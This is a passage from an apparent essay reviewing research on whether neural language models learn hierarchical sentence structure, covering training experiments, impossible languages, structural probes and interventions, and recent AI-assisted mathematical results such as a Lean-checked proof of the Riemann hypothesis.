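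In their example, "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question make up 21 tokens, including punctuation and a tag. A network trained only to produce the question learns to predict the last 10 tokens, most of which it can copy from the statement. A network trained on all 21 must also predict the statement, with nothing to copy from. To do that well, it has to learn which words can follow which subjects and clauses, so this training pushes it more strongly towards learning the grammar.

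Learning the grammar would favour the hierarchical rule if a hierarchical grammar were the simplest description of the sentences. Ahuja and colleagues tested this idea using the agreement task and Bayes' rule:

P(grammar | sentences) ∝ P(sentences | grammar) × P(grammar)

The first term on the right measures how well a grammar fits the sentences, and the second is larger for simpler grammars. A hierarchical grammar can describe noun phrases once and use the description for both subjects and objects, while a finite-state grammar has to repeat it in each position. Suppose that each additional rule halves P(grammar). If a finite-state grammar has eight more rules than a hierarchical one, its second term is 2⁸ = 256 times smaller, so its first term has to be 256 times larger for the two grammars to be equally probable.

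Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, but not in a case where the finite-state grammar scored higher. This supports the idea that simplicity matters, but it is a correlation in one small task and does not show that networks compare grammars. Ahuja and colleagues also removed selected attention heads and found parts of a single trained network that followed different rules, so the rule a network finally uses may depend on which of these parts comes to dominate.

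### Which sentences push a network towards hierarchy

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, suspected that the cause was centre-embedded sentences in the training data, which they define as those with a relative clause between the subject and its verb, such as "The dog that can bark will run". In training data without such sentences, English clauses tend to follow one another, as in "The dog will chase the cat that can climb", and a network can find most verbs' subjects a word or two back.

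Training on centre-embedded questions would reveal the correct rule, so Qin and colleagues varied only the statements that the networks copied. They trained 50 transformers on each mixture, differing only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its examples. When none of the copied statements had centre-embedding, all 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule for questions. When all of them did, the networks strongly favoured that rule. Every network in both groups handled familiar kinds of question perfectly.

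However, the copied statements include sentences like "My unicorns who the dog does see do wait", in which the main auxiliary agrees with a distant subject. McCoy and colleagues had already noted that this kind of agreement is a clue to hierarchy. The networks therefore had evidence that agreement follows structure, but they extended the idea to questions without evidence. Qin and colleagues compare this with David Lightfoot's 1989 proposal that children can learn a rule from simple examples if the rest of what they hear is rich enough.

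Their tense experiment is harder to explain this way, because the nouns before the main verb always had the same number in training. The networks were trained on sentences like "The keys to the cabinets are here" and "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", then tested on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are here". When only 5 per cent of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks did worse than chance on test sentences with a phrase like "to the cabinet". At around 50 per cent, most networks followed the hierarchical rule in both constructions. Training on centre-embedded sentences therefore seems to encourage hierarchical rules even when the agreement in those sentences fits both rules.

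Mixed data made the outcome unpredictable. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 training steps and calculated the average change in its accuracy on the generalisation set between tests. Accuracy stabilised in some networks and fluctuated throughout training in others. The stable networks ended at either 100 per cent or 0 per cent, having learned one rule or the other. When 10 per cent of the copied statements favoured the linear rule and the rest favoured the hierarchical one, networks trained on identical data could settle on opposite rules. A conclusion based on only one of these networks would therefore have depended on its random seed.

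Variety also mattered. Qin and colleagues controlled the number of different tree shapes among the copied centre-embedded statements:

| Different tree shapes | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the hierarchical rule works only for shapes seen in training |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable, with the hierarchical rule applied to new shapes |

When the training data contain only a few sentence shapes, a network can apparently memorise what to do with each, but a general rule is easier when there are many. But variety does not by itself favour the hierarchical rule. When 99 per cent of the copied statements had no centre-embedding, adding more shapes among the remaining 1 per cent made networks commit to the linear rule.

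Qin and colleagues think this competition also explains structural grokking. A network learns a rule without a long delay if the data clearly favour it. When different parts of the data favour different rules, the network may follow the linear rule first and switch to the hierarchical one later.

### Abstract patterns before specific ones

Researchers often describe language models as learning word-by-word statistics first and abstract rules later. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, June 2026) reports what at first seems to be the reverse order.

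One experiment used an invented language in which every sentence had a word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order, with a meaningless extra word at one end. N, P and Q were each split into halves, and P and Q were split again into quarters. Words from a given quarter of P could be followed only by words from the matching quarter of Q. A tiny transformer, with one layer and one attention head, learned to distinguish the four categories by about 24,000 training steps, the halves by 69,000 and the quarters by 134,000. The predictions of a hundred more networks showed the same order.

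Early in training, a network could rank all 40 Q words above every other word while mixing up the four quarters of Q. It sometimes gave a higher probability to a combination it had never seen than to one it had seen often, which a program that only stored word pairs would not do.

But the hierarchy in this experiment consists of word categories, not phrases. "A Q word follows a P word" is an abstract pattern, but it describes adjacent words, so an n-gram model that worked with categories could capture it. A network could therefore learn abstract patterns first and still follow linear rules. The study counts against the idea that networks begin by memorising particular word combinations, but it provides little evidence about when they begin to use trees.

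*Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (September 2026), a follow-up by Wang, Chen and colleagues, comes closer to the question. It uses an artificial language with two three-word patterns, BAA and ABA. Words of type M appeared in sentences with BAA, and words of type N in sentences with ABA. Both patterns have two A words and one B word, and the researchers balanced the data so that co-occurrence between individual words could not distinguish M from N. A transformer learned to distinguish A from B after about 4,000 steps and M from N after about 39,000. When the researchers replaced every BAA with ABA, another transformer never learned to distinguish M from N, even with 15 times as much training.

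The first transformer had therefore learned something about the pattern as a whole, not just which words occur together. It need not have learned a tree, because BAA and ABA differ in the order of three neighbouring words, and a program that recorded which three-word patterns occurred with which other words would also succeed.

### Adding a stack, and changing the network

If learning hierarchical rules depends so heavily on the data, a different network design might make it easier. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave networks a stack but no parse trees.

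An ordinary stack either adds an item or removes one, and training can't make small adjustments to an all-or-nothing choice. DuSell and Cotterell's simpler stack instead takes a weighted average of the results of adding an item, removing one and doing nothing. Suppose item x is on top with y beneath it, and the network assigns a weight of 0.7 to adding a new item v, 0.2 to doing nothing and 0.1 to removing x. The new top is then 0.7v + 0.2x + 0.1y. Their second type, a nondeterministic stack, tracks all possible sequences of actions, so the network can keep several analyses of a sentence open.

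A transformer with a nondeterministic stack gave an average probability of 32 per cent to the complete, correct question. Networks in earlier studies typically got no whole questions right. An ordinary transformer of similar size, with about 200,000 adjustable values, usually started with the right auxiliary but was more likely to complete the question according to the linear rule.

So a stack helps, but 32 per cent is far below what an English-speaking child could do. In the tense task, even the transformers with stacks tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. A second stack improved some results and worsened others. In German questions and English passives, transformers without a stack tended to follow the hierarchical rule. A stack therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for hierarchical generalisation.

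*Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (Voudouris, Barron and colleagues, 2025) compared neural network designs, but not transformers, across seven levels of artificial grammar. The networks learned from 800 strings of 12 letters and then had to classify 200 others as grammatical or ungrammatical. Colin Klein, whose argument about formats appears earlier, is a co-author.

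| Type of grammar | Feed-forward network | Simple recurrent network | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on neighbouring letters | 96.5% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Counting in repeating cycles | 86.8% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| Context-free | 92.5% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Context-sensitive | 92.8% | 93.2% | 96.5% |

GRUs did best at every level, and their lead over feed-forward networks, which take in the whole string at once, was largest on the context-sensitive grammars. But counting in cycles was harder for the networks than the context-free grammars were, although it needs only a finite-state machine. As with people, a grammar's place in the formal hierarchy did not predict how difficult it was.

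The high scores on context-free grammars are also poor evidence of nesting. All the strings had 12 letters, and some consisted of six letters followed by a matching six in the same order. A network that saw seven letters at a time could check these strings by comparing the first and last letters in each group of seven. Voudouris and colleagues point out that fixed lengths allow such finite-state strategies. Repetition in the same order isn't strictly context-free, so the context-free level combines two kinds of problem.

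### Does the preference carry over to another language?

A network that has learned that language in general is hierarchical should be able to apply this to a new language. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues tested this in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (October 2026), using small networks with the GPT-2 design and text from Wikipedia. They first trained the networks on English, German, Russian or Japanese, either with or without sentences that supported hierarchical agreement, which were those with deep embedding or another noun between the subject and the verb. The networks then learned English from text without any such sentences.

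Networks that never received the evidence chose the right English verb form only 51 to 56 per cent of the time in the main test, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary sentences alone were not enough for these networks to choose the form reliably, which fits Qin and colleagues' results. The table shows how many percentage points the first-language evidence added, depending on how many tokens the two stages shared.

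| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The first row is the most revealing. The "new" language there was English again, with identical grammar, but when the researchers gave every word a new code (last column), the benefit almost disappeared. An English speaker would still expect a coded version of English to have subjects and clauses, but these networks needed some familiar words before they could apply what they had learned.

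The design may have exaggerated this dependence because Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the networks' layers before the second stage, so only the vectors for individual tokens could adapt. The layers might have contained a general rule that the new tokens failed to connect with. The researchers also trained only three networks for each condition, and in a smaller test with naturally occurring sentences, only the English-to-English effect was statistically credible. At this scale, hierarchical preferences transfer weakly, if at all. Much larger models trained on many languages at once might show stronger transfer.

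### The objection from children

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their pretrained models generalised hierarchically only after "exposure to much more language data than human learners receive". If a model needs many times more text than a child, its success is weak evidence that children could learn the same way.

Training on realistic amounts of children's input has given mixed results. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on speech addressed to children, and the networks did not learn the hierarchical rule. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, Francesca Padovani and colleagues reported a similar failure in 2025. But in *How to Plant Trees in Language Models*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) found that models generalised hierarchically more readily when training started with child-directed speech. Simple speech may help at the start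 of training but not be enough by itself.

How much data a network needs depends on how clearly the data show the structure. The small transformers that learned the hierarchical rule were trained on about 100,000 short examples, far fewer than a child hears, although they went through them many times. Those examples came from a neat grammar with about 70 words, whereas real speech is full of rare words, interruptions and fragments.

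Children also have clues that text leaves out. McCoy and colleagues mention intonation, which often marks where phrases begin and end, and the situations in which people speak. They add that people may be more inclined than networks to treat different parts of a language in the same way, so evidence from agreement would affect how they form questions. With this help, a child might need a weaker innate preference for trees, or no such preference, though these experiments cannot rule one out.

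The amount of training data matters less when we ask what a trained model has learned. Someone who needed 10,000 lessons to learn chess still knows how to play. The objection about the amount of data applies to using models as theories of how children learn.

### Languages that nobody could speak

Chomsky and others object that language models learn too much. In a 2023 article, Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Linguists don't agree on what makes a language impossible, but a common suggestion is a language with rules based on word positions, such as "put the negative word third". If a model learns such rules as easily as English, its success with English does little to explain why human languages are the way they are.

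Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled each sentence at random, others used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, and others reversed some or all of the words. In one of the subtler versions, a marker for singular or plural came four words after the verb ("They clean his very messy books P"), whereas in the control language it came immediately after the verb ("They clean P his very messy books").

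The models learned English more efficiently, making better predictions after less training. They did worst on the random shuffles and next worst on the fixed ones. They also learned the marker rule better when the marker came straight after the verb. Kallini and colleagues concluded that their results strongly challenge the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

The commentary *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the models learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the hardest one was random. This is a fair objection to the random shuffle, because no learner can predict an order that has no pattern, but it is less fair to the fixed shuffles, which anyone who knows the rule can undo. Sentences shuffled by a fixed rule contain exactly as much information as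 the originals, so an ideal predictor would do equally well on both. The models' difficulty with them must have come from the models' own biases, perhaps a bias toward patterns among nearby words.

Results from later experiments differ on how closely those biases match the limits of human language. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the test to several language families. The models showed some humanlike preferences but did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that models fail to separate the two groups. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages without an independent measure of impossibility. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (February 2026) again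 found differences between natural and impossible languages.

In the title of a 2025 reply, the linguist Tim Hunter makes the criticism most relevant to sentence structure, that Kallini and colleagues "do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones". In the marker experiment, the marker goes straight after the verb under the control rule and four words after the verb under the impossible rule. Both rules refer to positions, so a model that prefers the first may just find short distances easier. A better test would compare a rule about positions with an equally demanding rule about phrases.

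In the question experiments, McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks perfectly learned "move the first auxiliary", a rule that linguists consider impossible in a human language, when trained on examples that required it. On that task, Chomsky is right that ordinary networks can learn both kinds of rule. But people can learn unnatural rules too, at least as puzzles, and many adults in Ferrigno's experiment learned to reverse a list of coloured shapes. A learner that can learn linear rules may therefore still use hierarchical ones, and which kind a network uses for English depends on its training.

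## Looking inside models: probes and interventions

Several mechanisms can give the same answers on any set of test sentences. With a neural network, researchers can look beyond the answers, because they can read and change every number inside it.

Probes and interventions let researchers test whether a network's activity contains information about a sentence's tree structure, whether the network uses that information, and whether it also does so on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. A network can contain the information without using it. In McCoy and colleagues' question experiments, simple classifiers could identify the main auxiliary from the internal activity of networks that then moved the wrong one.

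### Reading a tree from distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a network's vectors contain whole trees. A probe is a small model trained to read a property from a network's activity. Theirs looks for dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. Without "the" and "here", the tree for "The keys to the cabinet are here" is:

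```
are
└── keys
    └── to
        └── cabinet
```

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Cabinet" is right before "are" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, whereas "keys" is one link away. Anyone who knows all the distances can rebuild the tree by connecting the words that are one link apart.

The probe works like this:

1. Run a sentence through the network and take the vector h for each word from one layer.
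2. Multiply each vector by a matrix B, which is the same for every word and every sentence.
3. Calculate the squared distance between each pair of transformed vectors: d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).
4. Using sentences that linguists have already analysed, adjust B until the squared distances match the numbers of links as closely as possible. The network itself doesn't change.
5. On new sentences, calculate the distances and draw the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

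Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because that worked better, and a small example suggests why. Suppose B places "keys" at (0, 0, 0), "are" at (1, 0, 0), "to" at (0, 1, 0) and "cabinet" at (0, 1, 1). Each link is a step of length one in a new direction, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance equals the number of links. Three links separate "are" from "cabinet", and the squared distance between them is 1² + 1² + 1² = 3.

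They applied the probe to ELMo, a recurrent network, and to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. The table shows how many of the links in the linguists' trees the probe recovered.

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Link each word to the next, with no network | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before it processes any context | 26.8% |
| An untrained recurrent network using those word vectors | 59.8% |
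| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network is the most useful baseline, because it mixes information between words but has learned nothing about how they combine. ELMo scored 17 percentage points higher than this baseline and BERT-large scored 23 points higher, although the comparison is less exact for BERT because its design differs from the baseline's. The information also fits in much smaller vectors. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 entries, but increasing the size of the transformed vectors beyond 64 or 128 entries did not improve accuracy.

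Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows the probe's trees for four sentences with increasing numbers of plural attractors. The singular subject stayed close to its verb in all four, but the trees contained mistakes that no ordinary parser would make, such as linking "the" to a verb. BERT was also given the verb, whereas a model in an agreement test has to predict it.

BERT can use the words on both sides of each position, so these results don't show that a model reading from left to right builds a tree as it goes. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) describes fitting a probe of this kind to every layer of current large language models.

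### Did the network learn the tree, or did the probe?

Training a probe on correct trees could teach it grammar that the network never learned. Hewitt's later post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares the network to a camera. We can train a program to recognise dogs in a camera's pictures even though the camera itself hasn't learned to recognise them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could learn by itself. Their main example was a probe that gives each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and used the same label wherever the word appeared. No network could have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe could get them right only by memorising words or by luck. They define a probe's selectivity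 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A larger probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe may have scored slightly higher on the real labels because it is much better at memorising.

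The problem was worse for trees. The control task for dependency links again used random assignment, giving each word a fixed rule that attached it to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. The larger probe got 93.0 per cent of these meaningless links right and 92.3 per cent of the real ones. Its accuracy on real links is therefore weak evidence about the network unless a baseline does much worse.

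Control tasks only partly answer the objection, because they detect when a probe has memorised words but not when it has learned grammar from its training examples. A probe could learn that a noun just before a verb is usually its subject and still do badly on random labels. The structural probe is less able to learn such rules, because it compares two vectors at a time with a fixed formula and cannot use the rest of the sentence. It also failed when given only ELMo's word vectors without context. I think this answers the objection better than control tasks do.

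A probe's score also depends on its design. According to *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), a simple parser with the same number of adjustable values as the probe recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) reports that a probe not restricted to a linear map did better in six languages. Distances also omit some of the structure. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distances are not designed to capture both the type and the direction of a link, such as "keys" being the subject of "are" and not the reverse.

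So the 82.5 per cent score doesn't measure how much grammar BERT has learned, and a low score might only mean that researchers chose the wrong probe. But the gap between trained and untrained networks is strong evidence that training on ordinary text puts a lot of information about syntax trees into a network's vectors.

### Networks that learn a known grammar

Linguists disagree about the correct trees for many English sentences, but researchers who invent a grammar know its trees exactly and can control how hard they are to find. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on strings from context-free grammars with seven levels. The strings could be hundreds of symbols long, and in the hardest grammars they contained only three different symbols.

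Such strings are much harder to parse than brackets. In one of their grammars, one kind of phrase can consist of the symbols 1 2 and another of 1 2 1. After reading 1 2, a parser can't tell whether the phrase has ended, and the symbols that settle this may come much later. The standard solution is dynamic programming, which fills in a table of possible phrases from shortest to longest, as in Jerad and colleagues' construction.

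The networks learned to predict the next symbol without being given any parse trees. Given the first 50 symbols of a string, they could usually complete it grammatically. They could not have memorised the hardest language, which probably contains more than 10⁸⁰ strings. Linear probes could identify almost perfectly which phrases each symbol belonged to from the networks' internal vectors. BERT-like networks trained on the same languages encoded the deeper structure less well.

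Attention also followed the tree structure. Positions tended to gather information from the ends of phrases that were close in the tree, even when they were hundreds of symbols away in the text. Dynamic programming, which fills in a table of partial results, needs the same information to join one phrase to the next, so Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the networks use something like it.

Another of their results makes me cautious about that suggestion. They trained a network with attention fixed in advance, so that each position took plain averages of earlier symbols over windows of various lengths. It could not learn to attend to the ends of phrases, yet it learned the grammars better than the original GPT-2 design did. The attention patterns may still help the other networks parse, but they are evidently not necessary for learning these languages.

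It is also unclear how much of this carries over to English. Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars with neat layers to get clean results, and they don't claim the results hold for all context-free grammars. They rejected a grammar derived from real English sentences as too easy, because its strings averaged only 28 tokens and neighbouring words usually showed how to group them. A tiny GPT-2 with about 100,000 parameters could learn it. Training a model to predict the next word can therefore produce detailed internal trees when the language requires them, but something simpler might be enough for English.

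### Changing a network's activity

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by changing the network's activity and checking whether its output changes. Suppose a model is processing "The key" and is about to predict "is". In a method called activation patching, researchers replace the activity of one component with the activity it had for "The keys". If the model now favours "are", that component affects the choice of verb.

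Testing every component this way takes a long time, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. They calculate how steeply the output responds to a small change in each component and multiply that by how much the replacement would change that component.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used a refined version of this estimate to study number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They examined two models with eight billion adjustable values each: Llama 3, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23, designed for many languages. Single entries in a vector often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few features:

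x = b + Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + ε

Each vᵢ is the fixed direction for one feature, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature, b is a constant and ε is what the features don't capture. One direction might correspond to plural nouns.

For each language and grammatical property, the researchers trained a classifier on the model's middle layer and found the 32 features that influenced it most. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When they removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the Llama classifiers' average accuracy fell to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it nearly as much, to 64 per cent.

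These removals show what the classifiers depended on, but the models might depend on something else. To test the models themselves, a further experiment changed number, gender and tense features while the models translated sentences, and the translations changed in the intended ways. The models therefore use grammatical features that are more abstract than particular words or even particular languages, and a table of word sequences would not contain such features.

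But plural and past tense are properties of words rather than syntactic trees. The classifiers received the sum of the vectors for all the words in a sentence, so they could detect a plural without identifying which noun was plural. To choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model must also connect the verb to "keys". Lakretz and colleagues' experiments come closer to showing this connection, because switching off two units in recurrent networks reduced accuracy on agreement across an attractor, such as "cabinet", to chance.

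Futrell and Mahowald cite probes and causal interventions as evidence that language models represent hierarchical structure. They argue that these representations are abstract because Brinkmann and colleagues found features shared across languages. They also concede that models' internal parses can be wrong and do not always generalise as people's do. Their conclusion seems reasonable to me, but the shared features are much stronger evidence for abstraction than for hierarchy.

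"Hierarchy" can also mean the nesting of categories or places, which is unrelated to sentence structure. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of hierarchy in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, with examples such as dolphins among mammals, or Japan within Eastern Asia within Asia. In one version of Llama, they could edit the vector for an item so that the model favoured a different category, with success rates from 35 per cent for research topics to 67 per cent for places. A dog is an animal in every sentence, so a model can simply store that fact. But it has to work out the tree again for each sentence, because the same words can take different positions in it, as "dog" and "animal" do in "The dog chased the animal" and "The animal chased the dog".

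### Predicting what a network will do with new data

An intervention on familiar sentences shows what a network uses for those sentences, but the network might rely on something else for different ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (July 2025) asked in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* whether attention patterns on familiar data could predict which rule a network would follow on new data.

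Researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings made from one kind of bracket. Each training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. The two rules give different results for strings like `)(`, which have equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order.

All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of string. Some rejected nearly every string of the new kind, as the nesting rule requires, while others accepted nearly all of them, as counting requires. Eighteen single-layer networks instead accepted a new string if it started with an opening bracket. They could not have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have made them fail.

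Li and colleagues then looked at attention from the end of each familiar string. In some networks, an attention head distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened, which never occur in properly nested strings, from other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. Of the networks that rejected most of these strings, 68 per cent had such a head.

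This is an impressive prediction, but checking the nesting rule doesn't require a stack when there is only one kind of bracket. A network can track the depth of nesting, which must never fall below zero and must end at zero. It doesn't have to remember which opener belongs to which closer.

The researchers also examined 79 transformers trained on the question-formation task, which is closer to English. They looked for heads that attended to the main auxiliary just before the network produced the question. Judging from their figures, about 45 of the 59 networks with such a head followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. The head is a useful clue to whether a network follows the hierarchical rule, but there were many exceptions.

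They then tested whether the heads caused the behaviour by making attention uniform, so that each position gave equal weight to every earlier one. The results differed:

| Type of attention head | Use of the hierarchical rule on new data after the change |
|---|---|
| Brackets: always attends to the violations | Fell |
| Brackets: attends to violations only if the string ends with too many closers | Rose |
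| Questions: attends to the main auxiliary | Hardly changed |

The second row is surprising because heads of that type were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule, yet they seemed to interfere with it. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on new strings. Removing them increased nesting when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing either type tended to reduce nesting.

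The same change reduced accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on new ones. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the networks didn't need these attention patterns. Other parts of a network may compensate on familiar data but not on new data, so an intervention that has no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

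These methods provide good evidence that models trained on ordinary text contain information about trees, and more limited evidence that they use it. Whether they use it in general is much less certain, because the experiments that compare internal patterns with behaviour on new structures involve small networks and artificial data. A stronger test would alter the tree that a probe reads from a large language model, for example by bringing "cabinet" closer to the verb than "keys", and check whether the model switches from "are" to "is". The intervention would also have to work on constructions that the probe was not trained on.

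### Structure that weakens during training

The result of such a test could also depend on when researchers examine the network. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, June 2026) tracked the vectors in small transformers throughout training on artificial languages in which each context appeared with only one correct next word. According to a theory called neural collapse, long training in these conditions should eventually leave only information about the answer in a network's last layer. All contexts with the same answer would have the same vector, and the vectors for different answers would be equally far apart.

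In the simplest language, the answer combined a colour and a shape. Early in training, the vectors for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue squares, although nothing in the answers indicated that any two shared a colour. Later this pattern weakened, and the vectors moved towards the arrangement the theory predicts.

In another of the languages, brackets in the text marked a tree structure. The next word had to belong to the same category as an earlier word, and the tree determined which earlier word. In the researchers' example, the nearest earlier words are inside their own brackets, so a word further back sets the category. Early on, the networks' vectors grouped contexts by the correct category. This grouping later faded but did not disappear. It faded less in networks with shorter vectors, perhaps because they had less room to keep each answer separate.

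This doesn't mean that the networks lost the grammar. Zhao and colleagues measured how the networks arranged examples from their training data, not how well they handled new ones, and the categories could remain visible in earlier layers after they had faded from the last. The networks also trained on the same data up to 10,000 times, whereas large language models train on most of their text only once or a few times. Even so, a probe of only the last layer of a finished network could miss structure that the network had learned and still represented elsewhere.

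## What the record of models in use adds

Controlled tests of nesting use short sentences, and most of the training experiments use small networks. Outside the laboratory, people give much larger models much longer tasks, including research in mathematics. Nobody designs these tasks to rule out shortcuts, but surface statistics can hardly explain some of the models' recent successes.

### A proof and an algorithm

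On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns an estimate of how many primes there are up to n, which gives each number x a probability of 1/ln x of being prime. For n = 1,000,000 the estimate is about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the news under the ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

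The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after confirming that the code compiles and proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent checking programs had also accepted it.

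The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations. These are mostly definitions and proved statements, and some come from existing libraries. Five days later, a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the code in about 76,000 lines, and this version also passed Rubinstein's checks. The length of the original code therefore exaggerates how much reasoning the proof needs.

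Alpöge contributed a lot. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he had the models combine two quite different ideas from a simplified problem, and that he found the corresponding situation in the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine* for the contrast between this work, which took months of expert guidance, and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

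People contributed less to the second result. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). If a company wants to connect some towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. (This kind of tree has nothing to do with sentence structure.) A linear-time algorithm is one whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had a linear-time algorithm that relied on random choices, and one without random choices that was very slightly slower than linear. For decades, they had been looking for a linear-time algorithm that made no random choices.

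Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers, who say that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They say they then verified the argument carefully before simplifying and clarifying it.

### Why copying and local statistics are poor explanations

Claude had no finished proof to copy. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had privately shared a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI, but Mowshowitz describes it as a distinct attempt that is far from ready. Claude relied heavily on published work, however. Alpöge says its argument descends from one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and another number theorist told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

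Bender's point that "stochastic" already allows for new combinations therefore explains why the proof was new, but not why it was correct. Most new combinations of mathematical statements are false, and most of the true ones are useless for proving a given result.

Local word statistics have a further problem, because a step in a proof often depends on something much earlier. For example, a proof that there is no largest prime might begin by assuming that there is one. Later steps can use this assumption only until they reach a contradiction. A program that saw only the last few words could not tell whether the assumption still held. Assumptions can also be nested inside other assumptions, like brackets, and Lean rejects a proof that uses one outside the part where it applies.

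Small error rates also add up over a long chain. A system that got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete 10,000 dependent steps without a mistake about once in 22,000 attempts.

This calculation makes the achievement look harder than it was, because anyone writing Lean can run the checker on each piece and try again. Aaronson points out that several AI results without Lean proofs have had to be retracted, but none with Lean proofs have. So perhaps a model could produce plausible lines from surface statistics and rely on Lean to reject the wrong ones.

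But Lean checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it helps. If ten valid steps were available at each point, there would be 10⁵⁰ ways to take 50 steps, and almost none would lead to a proof, so finding one requires choosing promising steps. Alpöge made some of those choices for the Riemann hypothesis, but he says Claude made many of the later ones. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have made nearly all the important choices for the spanning tree algorithm.

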